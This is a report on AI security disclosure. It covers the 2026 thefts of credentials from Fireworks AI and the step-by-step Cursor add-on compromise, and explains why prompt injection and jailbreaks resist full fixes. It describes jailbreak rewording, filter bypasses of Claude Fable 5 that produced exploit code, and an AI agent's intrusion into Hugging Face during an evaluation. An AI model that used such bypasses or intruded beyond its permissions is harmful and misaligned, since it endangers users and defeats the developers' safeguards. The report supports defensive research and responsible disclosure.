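Other hosting companies learned much less about how the thieves had got in, which they needed to know. Three victims blamed stolen credentials, one blamed an outside supplier, and another blamed an old system. Zeabur published a full account and is closing down because of the incident. Railway published a preliminary report with a timeline. When Read and McCarthy updated their list in early November, three newly reported victims had given no indicators or description of the attackers' methods.

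It isn't clear how many thefts more detail would have prevented. Wiz found no single flaw behind the attacks and not enough evidence to blame one group for all of them. Nvidia's Brev service says its intrusion began on October 4, two days before Fireworks AI, the first company on Wiz's list, discovered its own. A report from Fireworks couldn't have prevented that intrusion, though it might have helped Brev detect it before October 20.

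### From Fireworks to Cursor

Fireworks runs AI models for other companies. On October 6, it found an intruder using its internal credentials, and it began telling customers the next day, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). It first notified the public on October 9. The intruder had read keys that some customers had stored with Fireworks, but the company had found no sign of access to models, training data or users' queries.

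On October 24 an intruder reached Fireworks's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day but didn't disclose the wider losses until November 9. These included billing records, parts of some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. Nobody has reported the weights in circulation, and unfinished weights may not be worth much to a thief.

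The customers' data has done more visible harm. Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal data such as their addresses and driving license numbers, according to the Russian business site Инк. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the attacker turned one stolen key into an attack on Cursor's own users. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes the steps:

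1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies shared. The attacker got the key and copied records of users' coding sessions.
2. Some of those records contained passwords or keys, which let the attacker into Cursor's internal tools.
3. On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons.

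The copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each computer it was installed on. It was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Cursor could have stopped the attack by cancelling the key before the first step. After that step, Cursor would also have had to find and replace the credentials in the copied records.

Cursor told users about the tampered copy on October 30 and explained how the attacker had got in on November 13. By then it had cancelled the key, replaced the exposed credentials and rebuilt its marketplace, so the explanation gave the attacker little to reuse. But it gave other companies good reason to check what they had shared with Fireworks and whether it included any passwords.

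The first notice included one detail that could have helped the attacker. Cursor said a key step in the attack would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The attacker could have used this to fix the malware, but would probably have noticed anyway that few infected computers were connecting. Users didn't need this reassurance, and it might even have persuaded some of them not to check.

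### Early and late notices

The gap between a theft and the first notice has ranged from a day to almost two years.

| Incident | Theft or discovery | First notice outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's tampered add-on | October 29, 2026 | October 30, to the public |
| Keys stored with OpenCode, a coding tool | October 16, 2026 | October 17, to affected users |
| Fireworks, first intrusion | October 6, 2026 | October 7, to customers |
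| Fireworks, second intrusion | October 24, 2026 | November 2, to Notion |
| Key stolen from METR | March 2026 | Later in 2026, to the public |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | July 2024, by a newspaper |
| Google's trade secrets | Uploads from May 2022 | March 2024, by prosecutors |

Early notices sometimes contained mistakes. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor at first named one version of the tampered add-on and later added a second. Someone with the second version could have read the first notice and wrongly felt safe. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was also falsely reassured. When Fireworks sent its first message on November 2, the loss seemed to involve only artificial test data. *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (UA.News) reports that investigators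 confirmed on November 8 that attackers had real conversations between Notion's users and its AI.

Even so, the early message helped Notion. It disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there the next morning, five days before the confirmation, which protected anything the attackers hadn't yet taken. Users who had typed passwords into the stolen conversations got no warning until November 9 at the earliest, 16 days after the intrusion.

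Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also published before it had complete information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an AI agent in the same week the company detected it, while staff were still checking whether customers' data was affected. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had occurred during an evaluation of its own models.

Even a one-day delay can be too long. Some OpenCode users had charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). The article quotes the head of a security company, who says some of the charges came before OpenCode disclosed the theft. OpenCode also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which issue the keys. That may have helped more than emailing users, since the issuer can block a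 key even if its owner never reads the email.

A theft from METR, an organization that tests AI models, shows how a late report leaves other companies exposed. In March 2026 a bug switched off the password check on a researcher's server, and attackers found an access key on it. They used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) says METR didn't notice immediately because its normal use was heavy and the key had no spending limit. Any company with a similar key could have set a limit the same day if it had heard about the theft. A warning in the spring would have reached the victims of the October thefts months ahead. METR could have given that warning with very little risk by leaving out the names of the server and the supplier of the credits.

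These comparisons are rough because companies don't time their notices at random. A company whose customers are receiving fraudulent bills has to explain them quickly, while one that has lost internal documents can wait. Early notices may therefore be associated with more damage, even if they reduce it.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they saw no threat to national security, believing the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

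The first reason is a good reason not to write to customers, who had nothing to cancel or change. But it doesn't address whether other developers were at risk. Their employees presumably discuss new models on internal forums too. If these developers had known about the break-in, they could have searched their own records for strange logins and moved technical discussions somewhere with tighter access. A general warning would have been enough to prompt the search, though knowing how the intruder got in would have helped them search for the right thing.

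The second reason depends on OpenAI having identified the intruder correctly, and on nobody else getting the material. A private individual can sell documents or have them stolen. Ties to a government are also hard to establish. In Ding's case, the FBI investigated a named employee and prosecutors presented their evidence at an 11-day trial, but the judge found it insufficient to prove that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a decision to warn other companies, so OpenAI could have had reason to warn them even if it was uncertain about the intruder.

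A detailed account from OpenAI could have shown other intruders that the forum was a good place to look for secrets and, if the way in was still open, how to get there. Those risks are reasons to leave out details or wait for a repair, but they don't justify more than a year of silence unless the repair took that long. OpenAI could also have warned other developers privately.

A criminal investigation can be a better reason to delay disclosure. Google has said it cooperated with law enforcement in the Ding case. If it had announced the theft as soon as it suspected him, he might have destroyed evidence or left the country. This reason applies only when there is a suspect who could be alerted, and only until the arrest.

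Several companies disclosed thefts promptly in October 2026 but said little about how they happened. OpenCode blamed a "legacy system", which is too vague for other companies to check for. The investigations had barely begun, so some companies probably didn't know the cause yet. Others may not have fixed the vulnerabilities, in which case it was reasonable to withhold the details for a few days. Withholding them after the repairs were finished would be much harder to defend.

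### Thefts missing from the record

All these cases are known because somebody disclosed them. If there have been N thefts, developers noticed a share d of them, and a share r of those became public, then

known cases = N·d·r

Nobody has a good estimate of what share of thefts AI developers notice, or what share of those become public. Suppose there are 10 known cases. If developers notice 80 percent of thefts and 90 percent of those become public, there have been about 14 thefts. If they notice 20 percent and 25 percent of those become public, there have been 200.

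Whether a theft becomes known probably depends on what the thief takes. Use of a stolen key shows up on the owner's bill, and leaked weights attract attention if somebody posts them. But a spy who copies weights or documents for private use leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never find out. Ding's uploads, for example, continued for about a year. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent stolen keys relative to quiet thefts of weights and research, which could do more damage.

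The missing cases also make it hard to judge whether silence is a good policy. People can criticize OpenAI's silence about its forum only because that silence eventually ended. The record wouldn't include a developer that avoided a second attack by keeping a theft secret, or one that lost research through the same weakness because the first victim had never mentioned it.

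## Model flaws that cannot be fully fixed

Some flaws in AI models can't be fully fixed in the way that a company can cancel a lost access key or close an open database. Developers can make jailbreaks and prompt injections fail more often, but they can't yet rule out that another version will work.

The usual argument for disclosing a software flaw assumes that the flaw can be patched. Without a patch, nobody knows how long the finder should keep quiet, and readers of the report have nothing to install. Bieringer and colleagues call it an open question how to apply responsible disclosure to AI. A warning can still lead people to rely less on the system or give it less access, and prompt engineers to work on partial fixes.

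The attack equation gives a rough test of whether that is enough. Suppose publication raises the share of attackers who know a working method from m₀ to m₁, and lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from s₀ to s₁. If nothing else changes, publication reduces successful attacks only if

s₁/s₀ < m₀/m₁

If publication doubles the number of attackers who know the method, the success rate has to fall by more than half for there to be fewer successful attacks. If ten times as many know it, the rate has to fall by more than 90 percent. An improvement that a private report would have produced anyway doesn't count as a benefit of publication.

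### Why blocking one input leaves others

In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web page and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection in language models may never have an equally complete fix.

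A language model takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks it to assess a CV, it receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's words in the same sequence. Developers can mark the CV as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. This makes an attack less likely to work, but the model still has no fixed boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the CV. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

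Correcting a coding error usually stops every exploit that depends on it, but a filter that blocks one malicious sentence doesn't stop the same request in other words. In an article on prompt injection, David C warns that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Jailbreaks, which the article doesn't cover, present much the same difficulty, because a model trained to refuse certain requests has to recognize them however a user phrases them.

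Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software errors. Willison, who writes a weblog about AI and software, describes how a researcher got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic fixed this by removing one of the tool's abilities, and publishing the details afterward was no different from publishing them after an ordinary software patch. Hidden instructions that could copy themselves between Word documents through Microsoft's AI assistant were harder to fix. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before the finder published, well over the 90 days Project Zero allows, and Willison reports that no fix yet covers the whole class of attack.

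Developers have mostly been cautious about promising a solution. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

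The best recent results are much more encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts worked against its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison wrote about those results, but later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code that he said worked 80 percent of the time. Willison agrees with a reader that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because Claude never followed hidden instructions, but a successful attack would still run the attacker's program on the user's computer.

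### Partial remedies

Developers can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, limit what an agent (a model that can take actions) can do, and ban abusive accounts. The figures below come from the developers' own tests of prompt injection and aren't comparable with one another.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | OpenAI: one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct attacks | About four months between the models compared |
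| Filters | Anthropic: attack success against Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6% with the original safeguards to 1.4% with improved ones | About three months between the two versions |
| Limits and checks on actions | Anthropic: attack success against Opus 5 fell from 3.8% to zero with filters and a check on each action | Removing an ability can be quick; redesigning a product takes longer |
| Account bans | No comparable measurement appears to exist | Minutes, once the developer has noticed the abuse |

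OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that could work 95 percent of the time or more on GPT-5.1 works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

Sol did much worse on another test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's sixfold improvement was against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The other test used indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI also found indirect attacks harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and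 Agent Risks* gives Sol's failure rates as about 0.05 percent for direct attacks and 3.77 percent for indirect ones.

A low failure rate on a single attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who can easily keep trying. Opus 5 failed 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt but 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, and many attackers can try more than 15 times.

Safeguards can also look much weaker against newer attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. By November, Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards had reached the 1.4 percent in the table. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on a newer test with stronger attacks, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7 percent of the time. The tests differ too much to show how fast the safeguards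 went out of date, but the 1.4 percent applied to one set of attacks, not to attackers in general. The same caution applies to the zero for Opus 5.

Training a model on more examples of attacks also doesn't reliably make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained one copy of it on each tool's successes. The first tool found 7,132 working attacks and the second found 4,282. When the researchers tried new attacks on tasks already known to be weak spots, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection didn't contain more kinds of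 attack.

If they are right, posting thousands of working prompts may help defenders less than explaining a few distinct kinds of attack. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organizations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would spread the cost of preparing the data and give developers time to adapt. The experiment suggests choosing those inputs for variety. A public batch would also give attackers inputs to copy, so its defensive value would have to be large to justify the release.

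The researchers' own method rewarded the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers who adapted over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10 percent of the 40 weak spots. A filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts under one attack, but it removed material the agent needed, and the agent completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks.

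Limiting an agent's access reduces the harm an attack can do, even if nobody recognizes the attack. David C recommends that a model reading text from an outsider have no more privileges than that outsider. An assistant that reads strangers' email would then be unable to open private files, however persuasive the email was. It would also be less useful to its owner, so many companies will be tempted to give it more access.

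Asking a person to approve each action is a weak substitute. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89 percent of those commands and let the other 11 percent through.

Account bans do little against prompt injection, because someone who hides instructions on a web page may have no account with the developer. Bans work better against jailbreaks, where the attacker is a customer, but a banned customer can open another account, as the resellers of access to Claude did.

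### Released weights

Once people have downloaded a model, a fix reaches their copies only if they choose to apply it, so developers cannot repair a copy that a criminal controls. Anyone running the model can also leave out its filters, and someone with enough skill can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Honest owners can still protect themselves. Anybody can download Qwen3-4B, the small model in the retraining experiment, and a company could harden its own copy in the same way, but it would first have to learn that it needed to. Bieringer and colleagues note that developers have adapted Meta's Llama models for uses as specialized as medicine. The original developer may not know who these owners are, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them.

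Delaying publication until a fix is ready does little to prevent misuse of a downloadable model. A published jailbreak may add little for people who can already remove the model's refusals, but it helps people who can't for as long as copies of the model exist. The jailbreak could also work on models hosted by their developers, because Bieringer and colleagues find that AI weaknesses generally aren't specific to one model. Before publishing a jailbreak for an old downloadable model, the finder should check whether it works on current hosted ones.

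Public weights are useful to defenders for the same reason. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep its own model confidential by demonstrating the cause of an incident on a public one. Other developers could then check their models for the same problem, provided the first developer had identified the cause correctly, which is often difficult.

The best chance to limit misuse comes before anyone releases the weights. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 text generator because it feared people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back was futile. The students showed that other people could build such a model, but not that every criminal who might have used GPT-2 could have done so.

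### Blaze and the master keys

Building owners faced a similar problem in January 2003, when AT&T researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a master key from an ordinary one. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), he warned that the method took little skill and left no evidence. Short of giving up master keys, owners could limit the damage by using a separate one for each floor, much as a company can limit what one AI agent can access. Less vulnerable locks existed, but few companies sold them.

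Blaze had spent several months quietly warning people in the lock trade, law enforcement and security. He published after seeing some evidence that the details were already circulating among criminals and judging that a wider warning would do more good than harm.

Many locksmiths were furious that Blaze had published the flaw. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls that most of their letters called him a moron because everyone already knew about it, and irresponsible because it was too dangerous to publish. Both complaints could be partly right, though he treats them as contradictory. Locksmiths and professional burglars may have known about the flaw while most tenants did not, so a resentful tenant with a key could have learned something from the publication.

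There is good evidence that the lock trade already knew these techniques for copying master keys. In *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, called them more than a century old and recalled working out the master key of a Las Vegas hotel during a locksmiths' convention. Blaze had heard that the industry had known for over fifty years without warning its customers. Customers kept buying vulnerable locks during that time, and safer designs sold poorly.

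In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, a mailing list reply, Cohen (2003) reasonably asked what the safer locks cost to make and how often burglars used this method. Robinson (2003), in *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack*, points out that an intruder can also pick a lock or break a window, so replacing every lock in a building might not have been worth the money. Blaze's warning gave no burglary figures, so it's hard to tell whether publication made buildings safer.

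Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, reported a common view in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. That may be true of many tenants, but it is a poor reason to withhold information from a hospital or a university, which could hire someone to judge the threat.

The case shows that secrecy can hide a flaw from customers without hiding it from criminals. It is less helpful for deciding whether to publish a new jailbreak, because attackers had known about the lock flaw for decades and each needed a key and time at a door. Someone who reads a working jailbreak can try it from anywhere within minutes.

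### The argument for publishing less

In November 2025 the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that people who test AI systems should stop posting successful attack prompts, because developers can't patch these attacks. According to Cox, hardening a model against 50,000 prompts still leaves almost endless variations, and an attacker can use a program to vary one published prompt until a version works. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes this argument and disputes it.

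Miessler replies that defenders gain from knowing how attacks work even if they can stop only 50 to 90 percent of them. He also says that serious attackers can already build such programs, and that the testers he knows never publish prompts that worked against a customer. He compares the dispute to an older one over Metasploit, a public collection of software exploits, and cites research that leaned toward openness. But his own AI system produced that research by having AI agents argue both sides, so it adds no new measurements of attacks.

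Whether reductions of that size make up for the increase in informed attackers depends on how hard it is to find a working prompt without help. Even if a working prompt can have endless variations, a given person might find very few of them.

Working attack prompts seem to be getting harder to find for people without special tools. In one of OpenAI's tests, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 percent of scenarios, while the GPT-Red model succeeded in 84 percent. Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. If a working prompt is that rare, publishing it gives most attackers something they probably wouldn't have found. Better defenses therefore weaken Miessler's claim that attackers already know such details. OpenAI published GPT-Red's results but kept the model private,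 so outsiders could see the extent of the problem without getting the tool.

### What each reply depends on

People who favor disclosure often say that it lets users stop relying on a weak system. This works best when the user is the likely victim and has an alternative. Someone worried about prompt injection can follow OpenAI's advice to use its browser agent while logged out of other websites, or choose a more resistant model. In Schneier's comparison, Sol was ten times as likely to fail as Opus 5, and a customer can act on that without seeing any of the attacks. But if a criminal uses a jailbroken model to defraud a stranger, the stranger has no product to stop using. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that letting users decide for themselves doesn't empower them when they have no good solution to choose.

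Companies that build products on a model can act on a warning by limiting what the model can access. To do this, they need to know what an attacker could make the model do, and their product must still work with fewer privileges. They seldom need the exact prompt, except to test whether a limit holds. Limiting access does not help against a jailbreak whose harm lies in the text the model produces.

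Nobody can keep a weakness secret if every model has it. Fortune (2025) reports a warning by Brave, a browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection. People have discussed prompt injection by name since 2022. But an attacker who knows that such attacks exist may not have one that currently works on a particular product. Bieringer and colleagues accept that most of the general weaknesses are known and want reports to concentrate on which ones attackers are exploiting. Developers could use that information to decide what to work on first. A report could name the kind of attack and describe the damage without including the text used in the attack.

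The claim that secrecy removes the pressure to redesign has the best historical support. Blaze says the lock industry left its customers uninformed for decades. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and David C credits a decade of breaches and leaks with pushing programmers toward safer defaults. But a safer design was available in both cases. Public embarrassment can push an AI company to limit its agents, but the company can't adopt a complete fix that nobody has invented. Much of the pressure to prevent SQL injection also came from the breaches themselves, so following that example would mean accepting harm from attacks before developers change their practices.

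Developers can feel some of that pressure without anyone publishing a working attack. Outsiders can run the same hidden tests on every company's models and publish the failure rates, as in the comparison of Opus 5 and Sol. The testers need to be able to keep their attacks private and replace them as developers adapt. Customers also need to care about the scores, since otherwise a developer with a popular but weak agent may lose nothing by leaving it as it is.

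## How jailbreaks spread and how developers are warned

Most jailbreaks are text, so anyone who sees one can copy it into a chat window. Researchers have counted the jailbreaks that people share and tested whether they work. The results help show how much time a developer has after a warning and whether fixing the reported prompt is enough, but they don't measure how much harm jailbreaks do.

### Where the prompts appear

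Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They drew on 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord chat groups, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mainly from users' own tags.

One study found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, 632 of them only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75 percent of them.

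These counts leave out anything people kept to themselves. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it. A developer that watches the public sites will therefore miss some of the jailbreaks in use.

Later counts of criminals' conversations are larger but harder to interpret. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) searched cybercrime forums for AI terms and found 808,526 threads, which it reduced to a sample of 97,895. The search terms included words as common as "model" and "prompt", so the totals don't measure jailbreaks or attacks, and some threads may not concern AI at all.

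### How long they keep working

Shen and colleagues found five jailbreak prompts that succeeded 95 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days. They didn't test it on each of those days, but a public prompt that old should have been easy for OpenAI to find and block.

OpenAI improved its defenses. Against the version of ChatGPT released on November 6, 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But the researchers raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48 to 86 percent by changing 10 percent of the words. OpenAI had apparently blocked particular wordings better than the methods behind them.

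In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. In another test, retraining the detector every week on its own judgments cut the share it missed from 4 to 0.3 percent, with no new human labeling. Most new jailbreaks were evidently similar enough to old ones for the detector to keep up. The test assumed that attackers weren't adapting their prompts to the detector, and an attacker who did would probably evade it more often.

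Piet and colleagues took their jailbreaks from Shen's collection and from old copies of a website where people posted and rated them. These public jailbreaks helped build a defense, though developers could have used the same prompts even if nobody had published them.

Some older methods still work on recent models. In 2026 the safety organization FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and, among the attacks it tried, none for the two strongest. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. So how long a published method stays useful depends heavily on which model an attacker uses.

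### Popular prompts and harmful ones

A widely shared jailbreak may do little harm. Suppose 1,000 people try a prompt and 300 get an answer the developer meant to prevent. If three of those 300 intend to hurt someone, and one of the three could have found the same information in a library, the jailbreak has given new help to two dangerous people. A prompt that only ten people know could do more damage if one of them is a capable criminal.

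Research on prompt injection also shows that the number of attacks in circulation is not a good measure of harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined instructions planted in web pages. They worked in only 5 of 800 trials on closed-source models and in 50 of 1,200 trials on small models.

There is some evidence that dangerous people are learning to use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks. A Russian-speaking criminal posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum on March 31, 2026, and another user replied to confirm the methods. By June 21 the criminal was back on the forum selling an automated hacking tool built on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Buyers wouldn't need to understand the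 tutorial. The account comes from a security company, Cato Networks, and doesn't establish that anyone broke into a system with the tool.

The data from Piet and colleagues can't show whether people use a jailbreak more after a news story or research paper about it. The data include dates, but the researchers simulated each day's attacks by drawing prompts from the website in proportion to their votes. The votes show which prompts visitors liked, not how many people used them against a real model.

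### Warning a developer

Developers are normally warned of a jailbreak before it is published through a form of coordinated disclosure, adapted to flaws that may never be completely fixed. The finder sends the developer a working example, and the developer confirms it and adds defenses. Someone then tells other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and the finder publishes an account that leaves out the working text.

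Shen and colleagues followed only part of this procedure. They warned FlowGPT and four developers whose models they had tested: OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks and LMSYS. Their list doesn't include Google, whose PaLM 2 model they also tested. They give no dates for the warnings. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the findings, although they also write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

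The researchers released their dataset of jailbreak prompts. The prompts were already public, so each one gave attackers little new information. But a sorted collection saves an attacker much of the work of searching 14 sources, and the researchers could have reported the same statistics without releasing it.

Barton-Cooper was more cautious. In October 2025 he emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. He included screenshots of the model's answers but redacted evidence that it had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the email without telling him, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. His later article with Gleave describes the email without giving the jailbreak prompt.

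### The Fable 5 report

A third case shows how a warning can go wrong even when the developer responds. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers got past the filters and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code to exploit one of them.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of Amazon's findings and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. In a statement that day, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon had contacted it before the government found out.

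After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Users got the model back on July 1. The new filter also blocks more of customers' harmless coding requests.

Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the suspension was out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so anyone with Amazon's evidence could repeat the test.

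The case suggests that officials need a way to judge a jailbreak's severity before they act. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a first version of a scoring system for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* lists four factors: what new capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and how easily others can find it. Publishing a working prompt makes a jailbreak easier to use and to find. Announcing only that it exists has much less effect on either factor, so the scores could also help someone who finds a jailbreak decide how much to publish.

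### What disclosure policies cover

Many people who find jailbreaks have trouble reporting them because the developer doesn't accept such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting any vulnerability. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

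| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Made-up answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages come from very few policies. The 27 percent for jailbreaking is three out of 11, and most of the 264 companies state no position. A company with no stated position may still accept a report. Cursor's policy, for example, didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

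Treating prompt injection and jailbreaking differently makes sense if a company thinks mainly about protecting its customers, because prompt injection can expose one customer's data to someone else. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only "a user's own session". This is true of the software, but a person who uses a jailbreak to get help with a weapon can hurt people who have never used Google's model.

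Companies also exclude flaws they don't know how to fix from their bug bounties. Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI wrote that problems with its models can't be fixed directly. It is reasonable, then, not to pay for every new wording of a jailbreak, but a company can still use reports to improve its filters. OpenAI and seven other companies offered a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems.

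### Bounties and nondisclosure agreements

The policies in that study run only to August 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the routes open to finders a year later.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid bounty covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Applicants need approval; a nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, findings and messages |
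| Anthropic | Paid bounty covering the same weapons | Applicants need approval; they can't disclose even fixed jailbreaks without consent |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid and open to anyone; finders can publish once they have agreed on timing, and can tell other developers |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No place to explain the method and no promise of action |
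| SpaceXAI | Email address | No stated terms |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program. Piao and colleagues classed both Google and Meta among the most active supporters of AI vulnerability reports, so a company can welcome reports of other AI bugs while refusing reports of jailbreaks.

A nondisclosure agreement gives the developer time to fix a jailbreak before criminals read about it. Secrecy is less necessary after the fix, but under both weapons bounties the finder still needs permission to speak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep prompts and dangerous answers secret but let finders describe the problem in general terms once it is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions that let finders tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's cyber program shows that a developer can accept most of these terms. Barton-Cooper and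 Gleave think the program is more open than the weapons bounty because the Fable 5 suspension put Anthropic under outside pressure, not because the risks differ in severity.

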